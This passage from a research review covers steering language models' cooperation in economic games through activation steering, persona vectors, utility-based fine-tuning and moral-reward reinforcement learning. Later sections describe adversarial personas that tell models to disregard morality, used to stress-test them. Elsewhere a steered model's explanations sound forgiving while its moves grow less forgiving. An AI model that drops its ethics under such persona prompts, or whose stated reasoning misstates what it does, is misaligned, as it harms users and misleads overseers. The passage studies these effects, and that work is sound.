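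Their account explains the single-round games well, but it explains the memory curse less well. Cooperation can be the better strategy when the game is almost certain to continue, yet reasoning made Llama defect most of the time in the trust game. Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium in such a game, so a model that reasons from a long record of defections may conclude that its partner won't change. Cooperation would then depend on the record as well as the stated incentives.

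## Finding and steering cooperation inside the network

A model computes many intermediate results between reading a prompt and choosing a move. Researchers have looked for cooperative tendencies in these results and changed the results directly, leaving the prompt and the weights alone. In small open models, this can shift choices a lot. In a dictator game, one model normally gave away 15 of its 100 dollars, but gave up to 55 after such a change. The changes don't always have the intended effect, though. One meant to make the same model more forgiving made it sound more forgiving but play less forgivingly in several games.

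### Reading and changing a half-formed decision

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. For each piece of text, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a probability for every possible next piece of text.

The logit lens applies that final step to activations from earlier layers. Applied after layer 15, for example, it gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. In a prisoner's dilemma, researchers can track the relative probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" from layer to layer. Readings from early layers are less reliable, because those layers may hold information in a form that the final step can't decode.

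The lens can't show what causes a choice. To test that, researchers change some activations while the model runs and see whether the choice changes. They can set them to zero (ablation), replace them with values recorded from another prompt (activation patching), or push them in a chosen direction (activation steering). If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, steering with strength α gives

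h′ = h + αv.

A negative α pushes the opposite way. A variant called clamping sets the amount of v in the activations to a fixed value c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v.

If h has only two activations, (3, 4), and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Clamping at c = 2 gives (2, 4), and the first activation would be 2 whatever it was before.

### The "cooperative override" in Llama 3

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, applied the lens to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and averaged the readings over 50 prisoner's dilemma prompts in which both players had been defecting for 5 to 24 rounds. The readings favoured "Defect" up to layer 23, counting from layer 0. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95.2 per cent at layer 30, and the last layer cut it to 39.3 per cent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos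 call the late rise a cooperative override, and argue that this model defects because its last layer corrects the override.

Two larger models also showed a late rise. The table compares the lens readings with how often each model cooperated in 50-round matches against a copy of itself, in per cent:

| Model | Highest late reading | Final reading | Cooperation, answering directly | Cooperation, reasoning first |
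|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2 | 39.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97.0 | 82.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.0 | 58.9 | 100 | about 15 |

The last column shows cooperation rates calculated from the published distances from equilibrium, assuming that both copies cooperated equally often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their play with reasoning. But they count the 70B model's distance of zero as full cooperation, and zero on their scale means mutual defection. The model with the highest final reading cooperated least when it reasoned. The readings fit the direct answers better, since only the 8B model defected in those.

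The larger models' cooperation was also conditional. Paired with the 8B model, they soon ended up in mutual defection.

#### Reversing the choice

The researchers then steered the 8B model along a single direction, the difference between its average activations under contrasting prompts. A strength of −5 raised the probability of defection from 60.7 to 99.5 per cent. A strength of +10 raised cooperation from 39.3 to 82.1 per cent, but the model's writing visibly deteriorated, and at ±20 it collapsed into repetition. When they instead clamped the direction at one position in layer 22, the text stayed fluent, and cooperation rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 per cent as the clamped value c rose from −30 to 30.

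These percentages compare only the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" right after the prompt, and the model might not have written either word next. In the published samples, it continued with "Please respond with your answer" without steering and "Please make a decision, and we" when clamped towards cooperation. No steered model played a match. Every prompt also showed a long run of mutual defection, so the results cover only one of the four situations in a fingerprint.

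The direction is also hard to find again. When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, they got directions that were nearly identical to each other but almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping the new directions at 30 produced between 8 and 51 per cent cooperation, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original.

#### Other games and other words

The original direction also affected the stag hunt, in which two players get 4 points each for hunting a stag together, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Steering that raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to hunt hares. Since the stag is the cooperative option, the direction doesn't seem to represent cooperation in general. In the battle of the sexes, steering had an effect only at strengths that ruined the model's writing, and in matching pennies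 it gave no reliable control.

The labels of the moves made a large difference. These are the cooperation rates in versions of the prisoner's dilemma with equivalent incentives, in per cent:

| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral description, same labels | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral description, same labels, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
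| Neutral description, "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

When the options were labelled "Circle" and "Square", the late rise in the 8B model disappeared. Its reading at layer 8 now favoured the cooperative option by 99.3 per cent, so the early preference for defection in the named game probably did not come from calculating the equilibrium. In other games with these labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first.

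The override also can't fully explain the 8B model's play. Its lens readings were almost the same in the first three versions, while its cooperation rate went from 2 to 100 per cent. This may be partly because the lens prompts always showed mutual defection, whereas in a match the model sees its own earlier moves.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models are competent to play equilibrium strategies, but that a word-triggered circuit suppresses this play. Their own tests on 48 random games with neutral labels don't support the claim of competence. Qwen 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the games, and Llama 70B in none.

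#### The base model

The override was stronger in the base version of Llama-3-8B, where the probability of cooperation passed 60 per cent by layer 13, peaked near 99 per cent at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high through the final layer. Instruction tuning therefore didn't create this model's pull towards "Cooperate", and seems to have weakened it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the pull comes from the cooperative tone of human writing, but they didn't test this.

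The base model's figures come from an earlier set of prompts, on which the instruction-tuned model peaked at about 80 per cent instead of 95, so the exact peaks are less informative than the different endings. The result also covers only one model and one pair of words. The comparison of seven model families in the previous section included base models that almost never cooperated in some games.

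### Directions for altruism and forgiveness

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, started from a trait instead of a game. They computed a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity, volunteering and helping co-workers.
2. For each dilemma, the researchers collected answers under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest.
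3. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers kept pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
4. They averaged Qwen's activations over each answer and subtracted the self-interested average from the altruistic one.

The persona vector is the mean of these differences over the n pairs they kept:

x = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ).

Here Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations for the altruistic and self-interested answers in pair i. While the model plays, steering changes its activations a at layer 20 of 28 to

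a′ = a + βx.

Unlike the persona prompts in an earlier section, this adds no description of a character to what the model reads.

The model then made single decisions in six games: the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, the prisoner's dilemma, an overfishing game and an apology game, in which it decided how much to pay a partner who had lost 100 dollars because of it. Positive steering made it cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma and offer more in the dictator, ultimatum and apology games. In the dictator game, its offer rose from 15 to 55 dollars at β = 3. The vector came from everyday dilemmas, so its effects carried over to situations that were not used to build it.

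Negative steering worked poorly. It made the model slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but at more negative values, offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think their override explains the asymmetry, because pushing against an active process can only suppress it. In their own experiment, though, a steering strength of −5 had a much larger effect than +5.

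Negative steering can work with a vector built differently. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. They looked for features that differed when Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to play the dictator game as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Replacing those features' values under one prompt with their values under the other shifted giving in the expected direction.

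They then combined the differences into a steering vector and used it in other games with a neutral prompt. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering. Steering also moved contributions to a public good in the expected directions, but hardly changed answers to three numerical puzzles. In the ultimatum game, however, positive steering raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A more altruistic responder should accept less, so the vector may promote equal shares more than altruism.

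#### Sounding forgiving and playing forgivingly

Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight situations, most of which described a partner's past behavior. In one, the partner had cooperated for three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then defected.

As β rose, GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers as more forgiving in every game, but the steered model's decisions became less forgiving in the trust game, the costly punishment game and the choice of a partner. With strong steering in the trust game, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious amount, around 30 dollars. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the partner and stress what it could gain by investing.

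The altruism vector produced a smaller gap between ratings and payments. In the apology game, ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while payments rose by only half. Anyone who judged the steering by the model's explanations would have overestimated its effect or got its direction wrong. GPT-4.1 mini also helped select the answers used to build the vectors, so part of the rise in its ratings may reflect its own criteria for forgiving language.

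#### Expectations of the other player

A model's generosity could also depend on how generous it expects others to be. Sun and Zhang therefore computed separate vectors for expecting altruism and forgiveness from others, and rewrote the games so that the model predicted its partner's choice. The expectation vectors shifted these predictions more, and more reliably in the intended direction, than the vectors for the model's own behaviour did. The two kinds of vector overlap, but it may be possible to make a model more generous without making it equally trusting.

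Changing what a model expects doesn't always change its move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-option games against opponents who chose each option with a fixed probability. A linear probe, a simple formula trained on the models' activations, estimated that probability more accurately than the models did when asked. When the researchers steered the models to expect a different opponent, play moved towards the right response in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

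Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the models' actual moves in about 95 per cent of games. GPT-4 had a similar problem with taking turns in the battle of the sexes.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is as easy to undo as an instruction or a low-rank adapter, because the model returns to normal once the software stops adding the vector. To undo ordinary fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy of the old weights. Within a match, though, the effects of steering could continue after the steering stops, as with messages.

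Steering can also offer finer control than prompting. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose between 50 tokens and a coin toss for a prize. Telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking changed nothing, while "slightly" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. By adjusting the steering strength, they could set the prize at which it switched to the coin toss from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

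Steering's advantage over prompting was smaller in the ultimatum game, where worked examples in the prompt gradually moved the lowest acceptable offer from about 10 to 40 tokens out of 100. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards steering, because the researchers searched for the right steering strength for each target but tried only a few prompt wordings.

Side effects are the main argument against steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, so the results may not carry over to games. The table shows some of the changes for the 2-billion-parameter model in English, on scales from 0 to 2:

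| Method | Gain in the target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a steering method that learns when to push harder | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The fine-tuning figures cover only 13 concepts, while the others cover 50. Across a wider set of side effects, any steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also did more damage. The difference of averages, the closest of these methods to Sun and Zhang's, did badly.

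Side effects can also be hard to predict. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three open models, steering one behaviour can strengthen a second while steering the second weakens the first. The similarity between two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of such effects. A developer who steers for altruism would therefore need to test separately for changes in honesty or caution.

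Prompting also worked better than steering overall in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), although steering could match or beat it for the broadest traits. If that holds in games, steering may suit a general trait like generosity better than a precise rule, such as forgiving one defection in ten.

### Small models and single decisions

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for closed models like GPT-5. The game experiments above therefore steered open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. There appear to be no comparable results for the leading closed models, though their developers could run such tests.

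Most of the experiments also steered only single decisions. To find out whether steering changes a model's fingerprint, researchers would have to steer it throughout whole matches against partners who sometimes defect.

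## Supervised fine-tuning on the choices of a specified utility function

Developers can also write down what a model should value as a formula, calculate the best choices under that formula and train the model to make them. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a 2025 experiment in which they and a colleague did this with GPT-4o. They trained one version to be selfish and another to be moral, using only prisoner's dilemmas. Both versions then played two other games differently from the original model. But the selfish version often returned money it could have kept, and both versions rejected offers they should have accepted under either formula. They seem to have learned typical answers more than the formulas behind them.

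### The utility function

The training game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to move first and decides beforehand what to do in every case. A strategy x therefore specifies whether to cooperate when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. The player also has beliefs ŷ about how often other people cooperate in these three positions.

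The formula for a player's utility is

u = (1 − κ) · (own points if others play ŷ) + κ · (own points if the other player also plays x) − α · (points behind) − β · (points ahead).

All four quantities are expected values, averaged over the two roles. The parameters are:

- κ, the weight on morality
- α, envy, or how much the player dislikes earning less than the other
- β, guilt, or how much the player dislikes earning more than the other

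The moral term measures how many points you would get if the other player acted as you do, an idea that comes from Kant's ethics. It differs from altruism because it doesn't include the other player's points.

Homo economicus, the selfish agent, has α, β and κ all equal to 0. Homo moralis, which the economists Alger and Weibull introduced in 2013, has a κ above 0, and the team set κ to 0.5. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favours a κ equal to the degree to which similar players tend to meet, which is 0 if players meet at random.

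### One game worked out

In one of the training examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 points and mutual defection gives each 38. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 90, and the cooperator gets 34. The agent believes that 33 per cent of others cooperate when moving first, 28 per cent cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11 per cent cooperate after the first mover defects. These were the rates among 112 people in an earlier experiment.

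Homo economicus defects whenever it moves second, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. When it moves first, cooperating yields an expected 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points and defecting yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The chance that its partner will reciprocate therefore makes cooperation the better first move, although Homo economicus never reciprocates when it moves second.

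Homo moralis gives equal weight to its expected points and the points it would get if both players used its strategy. These are the results for four of the eight strategies, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Moving first | After C | After D | Expected points | Points if both play this way | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | D | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| C | C | D | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
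| C | C | C | 48.3 | 81.0 | 64.7 |
| D | D | D | 49.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |

The other four strategies average between 43 and 56, so homo moralis cooperates first and then reciprocates. In this game, any κ above about 0.07 would produce this behavior.

### The training examples

The team generated 400 examples for each agent, with different whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example contained a description of the agent's goals, the rules of the game, and an answer that worked out the best strategy step by step. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples through OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service. By contrast, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, build moral values into the reward for reinforcement learning.

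For 320 of the 400 examples, the team kept only games in which the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as an altruist. This makes the intended preference clearer, but it also makes some answers much more common than in randomly chosen games.

The published template for the moral agent's reasoning also contains an error. Its rule for responding to a defection uses the wrong case, and in the example above it would lead to cooperation, which is not the best strategy. Some of the written reasoning may therefore have conflicted with the correct answer.

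### Play before and after

The team tested each version in 50 sessions of 18 games, with six sets of payoffs for each of three games. The trust and ultimatum games were simpler than the usual versions. In the trust game, the first player either invests or doesn't, and the second either returns a fair share or keeps the larger part. In the ultimatum game, the first player chooses between an equal split of 100 points and a fixed unequal one, which the second player can reject. These are the average rates, in per cent:

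| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: return a share | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

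The selfish version changed the most, as it stopped reciprocating in the prisoner's dilemma. The original GPT-4o still reciprocated almost every time, even when told to be purely self-interested.

But the selfish version also cooperated first in all six dilemmas. Under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first has a higher expected payoff than defecting in only one of them. Under the model's own stated beliefs, it does in none, because nearly as many people would cooperate after a defection as after cooperation. The team suspects that the selection of training examples caused this behavior. The model may have learned "cooperate first, then defect" as a standard answer.

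The moral version played five of the six dilemmas almost exactly as GPT-4o did, so these games are weak evidence of what it learned. In the sixth, however, mutual cooperation gave 45 points each, or 90 in total, while one player exploiting the other gave 90 and 10, or 100 in total. Homo moralis should not reciprocate with these payoffs, and the moral version reciprocated only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o. This suggests that it had learned something about payoffs as well as a habit of cooperating.

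#### Transfer to the other two games

A selfish player should never return money in the trust game, whatever it believes about others. The selfish version still returned it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for GPT-4o. It also returned money more often when keeping it paid 90 points (66 to 82 per cent) than when it paid 80 (24 to 40 per cent), the opposite of what we would expect from a selfish player.

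Training worked less well in the ultimatum game, where both versions moved away from their formulas' optimal behaviour as responders. Rejecting an offer left both players with 10 points, and even the worst offer was 15, so accepting every offer was optimal under both formulas. The original GPT-4o accepted every 60–40 split and 54 per cent of 85–15 splits. The selfish version still accepted every 60–40 split but no 85–15 split, and the moral version accepted 67 per cent of 60–40 splits and 2 per cent of 85–15 splits.

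One likely reason is that the training answers contained step-by-step calculations, but the test limited replies to 20 characters, so the models could not write out any calculation. Reasoning models needed no fine-tuning to play selfishly. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never cooperated, invested or offered an equal split, and it accepted every unequal offer.

#### Sensitivity to the instructions

The team also tested versions without the cues about the agent's identity that it had otherwise used in fine-tuning. It concludes that the cues had little effect, but some of the differences are large. The selfish version returned money in the trust game 9 per cent of the time without the cues and 55 per cent with them.

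The moral version also followed its formula more closely. In the dilemma where exploitation produces the highest total, it always defected first, never reciprocated cooperation and always cooperated after a defection. This is the best strategy under the formula, since two such players would reach the 100-point total, and a fixed habit of being nice could not produce it. The prompts therefore affect how much of the utility function the model appears to have absorbed.

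The original model, GPT-4o, was also sensitive to its instructions. After a defection, it cooperated 2 per cent of the time with the team's instructions and 95 per cent with those the human subjects had received.

### Estimating preferences from play

The team then worked backwards from choices to parameters. It assumed that the probability of each strategy is proportional to exp(u/λ), where λ measures noise, and found the parameters that made the observed choices most likely:

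| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy, α | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt, β | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Morality, κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Noise, λ | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 2.41 |

The moral version's κ came close to the target of 0.5, but its β missed the target of 0. The selfish version's β fell a lot, but its κ rose instead of falling to 0.

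The estimates of κ are hard to interpret. If a model predicts that others will play as it does, the moral term equals its ordinary expected payoff, and no one can tell from the data how much weight each has. The moral version had this problem, because in most of the dilemmas it predicted that about 90 per cent of people would choose as it did. These predictions also show that it hadn't adopted the much more pessimistic beliefs in its training examples.

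Chen and colleagues' later article gives different figures for the original GPT-4o, with guilt at 0.67, envy at 0.18 and a morality weight indistinguishable from zero. The human benchmark also varies. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reports a morality weight for people of 0.26 when the decisions were described neutrally and 0.23 when they were presented as a market, both more than twice the 0.10 in the table. Their guilt fell from 0.19 with the neutral description to 0.10 with the market one.

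A model that plans badly can look selfish or generous when it is neither. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences together with short-sightedness, random lapses and a tendency to repeat moves. The study tested three open models with about 30 billion parameters in a public goods game and two other dilemmas, which lasted up to five rounds. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

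However, preferences estimated from 15 sets of one-off choices, ten of them established tests, poorly predicted how the models played the dilemmas. The models valued the other person's payoff about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas. The team's parameters also come from single-round games, so they may not describe how the fine-tuned models would play over several rounds.

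### Prices, cars and safety tests

The team also had pairs of agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Competition in a single round would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. These were the average prices in the last 20 rounds when both sellers were the same version:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect profits | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
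| Explore, including undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The formula's moral term encourages collusion, because a firm would earn the most by charging the monopoly price if its rival copied its price. The formula also has no term for customers. The moral version's low prices therefore conflict with the formula, although the team sees them as consistent with Kantian preferences.

With the study's demand function, two such agents would settle in a single round where

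4(p − 1)(1 − s − κs) = 1.

Here p is the price, the cost is 1, and s is each seller's share of potential customers. The price is 1.47 when κ is 0, about 1.71 when κ is 0.5 and 1.93 when κ is 1. The moral version's price of 1.44 under the exploratory prompt is below all of these, so something other than the intended preference must have produced it. There were only three runs per prompt. The selfish version's price averaged 1.73, well below the monopoly price that Chen and colleagues say it settles at.

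In another test, the models considered buying a self-driving car that would either protect its passengers or save the most lives. A selfish buyer who expects to be a passenger should prefer the car that protects passengers. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy that car at 0 out of 100 when travelling with a relative and 1 when travelling with a co-worker. Its ratings for the car that saves the most lives were higher, at 20 and 88, so its selfishness evidently did not carry over to this decision.

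On a safety benchmark, resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues credit the Kantian training, but they report only one fine-tuned score for this benchmark and include no comparison with a model trained on 400 unrelated examples. The improvement might come from fine-tuning on careful reasoning of any kind.

### Contrary prompts, repeated play and other models

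The moral version still reciprocated in most dilemmas even though the test instructions told the models to maximise their own points. This is only weak evidence that the effects of its training persist under a contrary prompt, because the original GPT-4o also reciprocated under the same instructions. A better test would tell the moral version to exploit its partner.

The team also didn't test either version in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it's unknown whether the models' fingerprints changed. The cooperation of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral carried over to other repeated games, but its training examples came from selected pieces of reasoning instead of a utility function.

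Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, have since trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a specified utility function for choosing between investment portfolios. The function is

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation and b measures aversion to risk. Instead of training the model on written answers, they adjusted its weights until the relative probabilities of "A" and "B" matched those implied by the function.

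Buchanan and Foster used two target values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 from the trained models' choices between new pairs of portfolios. They say both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. By their own standard errors, both lie slightly outside, but the models still came much closer to their targets than the GPT-4o versions did.

The task was also much easier, because the model made a single choice with no other player involved and the new portfolios were of the same kind as those in training. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the trained risk attitude would persist when the model reasons for longer, or whether it would affect decisions other than portfolio choice.

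## Reinforcement learning with moral rewards

Developers can build a moral rule into the reward and let the model find the moves that score well, instead of writing out the right answers. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used such rewards to make a small model cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to partly undo selfish play that earlier training had produced. But the model's play broke down when they swapped which label stood for which move. A later study found that moral rewards made a larger model more resistant to instructions to behave badly, though it tested this in short stories, not games.

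Models without such training did not consistently put ethics ahead of payoffs in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), and more capable models were generally no better. The study added moral contexts to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, so that earning the most meant, for example, breaking a contract.

### Rules written as rewards

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves neutrally labelled "action1" and "action2". They trained a low-rank adapter with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour.

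They compared rewards based on different ideas of what makes a move good. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, while utilitarianism judges it by the total welfare it produces.

| Reward | Score for each move |
|---|---|
| Payoff only | Own points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own points + partner's points |
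| Payoff and deontological | Own points, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated |

Under all four rewards, an answer that was not a legal move scored −6.

These rewards favour different fingerprints. In a single round with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players earn 6 points in total if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if both defect. Cooperating therefore earns the model a higher utilitarian reward in that round whatever the partner does. This pushes all four probabilities in the fingerprint towards 1 and leaves the model open to exploitation.

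The deontological reward affects only P(C|CC) and P(C|DC), the two cases in which the partner has just cooperated. When the partner has just defected, both moves score 0. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation therefore earn the same perfect score, and the reward doesn't determine whether the model retaliates.

When the game payoff is added to the moral reward, the best moves are those of tit-for-tat. Defecting earns more if the partner has just defected, because there is no penalty. After the partner has cooperated, defecting gains 1 or 2 points but incurs a 3-point penalty. A model may still not learn these moves. According to a model card from moralgym, a similar combined reward produced strict reciprocity in Gemma 2 2B but nearly unconditional cooperation in Mistral 7B.

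### Learning and unlearning selfish play

Gemma learned to defect when trained on payoff alone and to cooperate when trained with the moral rewards. The results of training on payoff depend heavily on the training partner, which the next section discusses in more detail.

To see whether a model could unlearn selfish play, Tennant and colleagues started training with the payoff reward and switched to a moral reward at episode 500. The model began to cooperate more, but the change was partial. The result is still useful because a developer may discover an unwanted tendency only after training and want to correct it without starting again.

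However, the model could have learned either to avoid exploiting a cooperative partner or merely to answer "action1" more often, since both would raise cooperation in the training game.

### Transfer to other games

The researchers also tested the trained models on four other matrix games, including the stag hunt and chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games, which suggests that the models had learned more than a response to one set of payoffs.

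But the models no longer played well when the researchers swapped the meanings of the action labels or reordered the payoff matrix. An agent maximising the total payoff would choose the option with the higher total, whatever its name or position. The models must have relied at least partly on labels and positions, and the same shortcut could explain some of their success in the other games.

An and Du make a related criticism in the study of moral dilemmas discussed below. They argue that the training and test games are so similar that it is hard to prove the models learned a general moral framework. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o versions faced a harder test in this respect, because the trust and ultimatum games differ from the prisoner's dilemma in their moves and roles.

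*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests transfer to settings much further from matrix games. Models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the training game also had to match the model's ability.

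The choice of game may therefore matter as much as the moral rule. One possible explanation for the difference is that a model can do well in a two-player game by cooperating if its partner did, but in a public goods game, where several players may behave differently, it may have to learn something closer to concern for a group.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the move

A model can make a cooperative move for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, therefore compared a reward for moral actions with a reward for moral reasoning. The two formulas are

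R = payoff + 0.5 · action reward

and

R = payoff + 0.5 · reasoning reward.

The first formula follows Tennant and colleagues in combining payoff with a deontological reward for actions. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 4. The score depended on whether the reasoning was consistent with deontological ethics, how good it was, whether it supported the chosen move, and whether the model seemed to be gaming the test. The second formula has no separate reward for moral actions, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of rewarding the reasoning.

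Singh used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each in four conditions: untrained, trained on payoff alone, trained on payoff and actions, and trained on payoff and reasoning. Training again used the iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat.

The tests instead had the models read 30 short stories about matters such as corruption, loyalty and the allocation of scarce resources, and choose one of four actions in each. Every action had a score from 0 to 1 for features such as harm and deception, and a lower average meant a more ethical choice. The models then read the same stories with an adversarial persona, an instruction to adopt an outlook or role that disregards morality. Some of the five kinds of persona appealed to authority, while others asked the model to play a fictional character.

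The table shows how much the scores rose under these personas, averaged over all five kinds. A larger number means the model's choices became less ethical.

| Model | Untrained | Payoff only | Payoff and actions | Payoff and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

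In the largest model, both moral rewards cut the effect of the personas by about 80 per cent. Rewarding the reasoning was no better than rewarding the actions. It did slightly worse in Gemma 9B and slightly better in Llama, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Moral training changed the models' choices much less when no persona was present. Gemma 27B's score improved from 0.048 to 0.035 with the action reward and 0.032 with the reasoning reward. Gemma 9B's score got slightly worse, rising from 0.050 to 0.072 with the action reward and 0.067 with the reasoning reward. This makes the result easier to reconcile with *Pedagogical Games*, where two-player games did not reduce harmful actions. Training on such a game may protect existing good behaviour from hostile instructions without improving it much.

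#### A larger test and a random reward

Singh then retrained Gemma 27B with personas in a quarter of the training episodes, using five training runs for each condition, and tested it on 205 stories. The personas raised the score by 0.175 in the untrained model, 0.045 after training with the action reward and 0.030 after training with the reasoning reward. This time, rewarding the reasoning had a small but consistent advantage.

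Two other versions received a random reward between 0 and 4. The personas raised these versions' scores by 0.168 and 0.177, almost as much as in the untrained model. One of the two had also seen personas during training, so exposure alone did not make the model resistant.

The random reward is a good comparison for the reasoning reward, because both gave every reply a score from 0 to 4. It is a weaker comparison for the action reward, which applied in only 10 of 3,040 replies. Gemma 27B already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds before training, so there was little bad behaviour to correct. It's surprising that such a rare reward could change the model's choices in unrelated stories so much. Singh suggests that a few consistent rewards can push the model in a moral direction, but acknowledges that some other property of rare rewards could be responsible. Training with an equally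 rare reward unrelated to morality would help to separate the two explanations.

#### What the training did not fix

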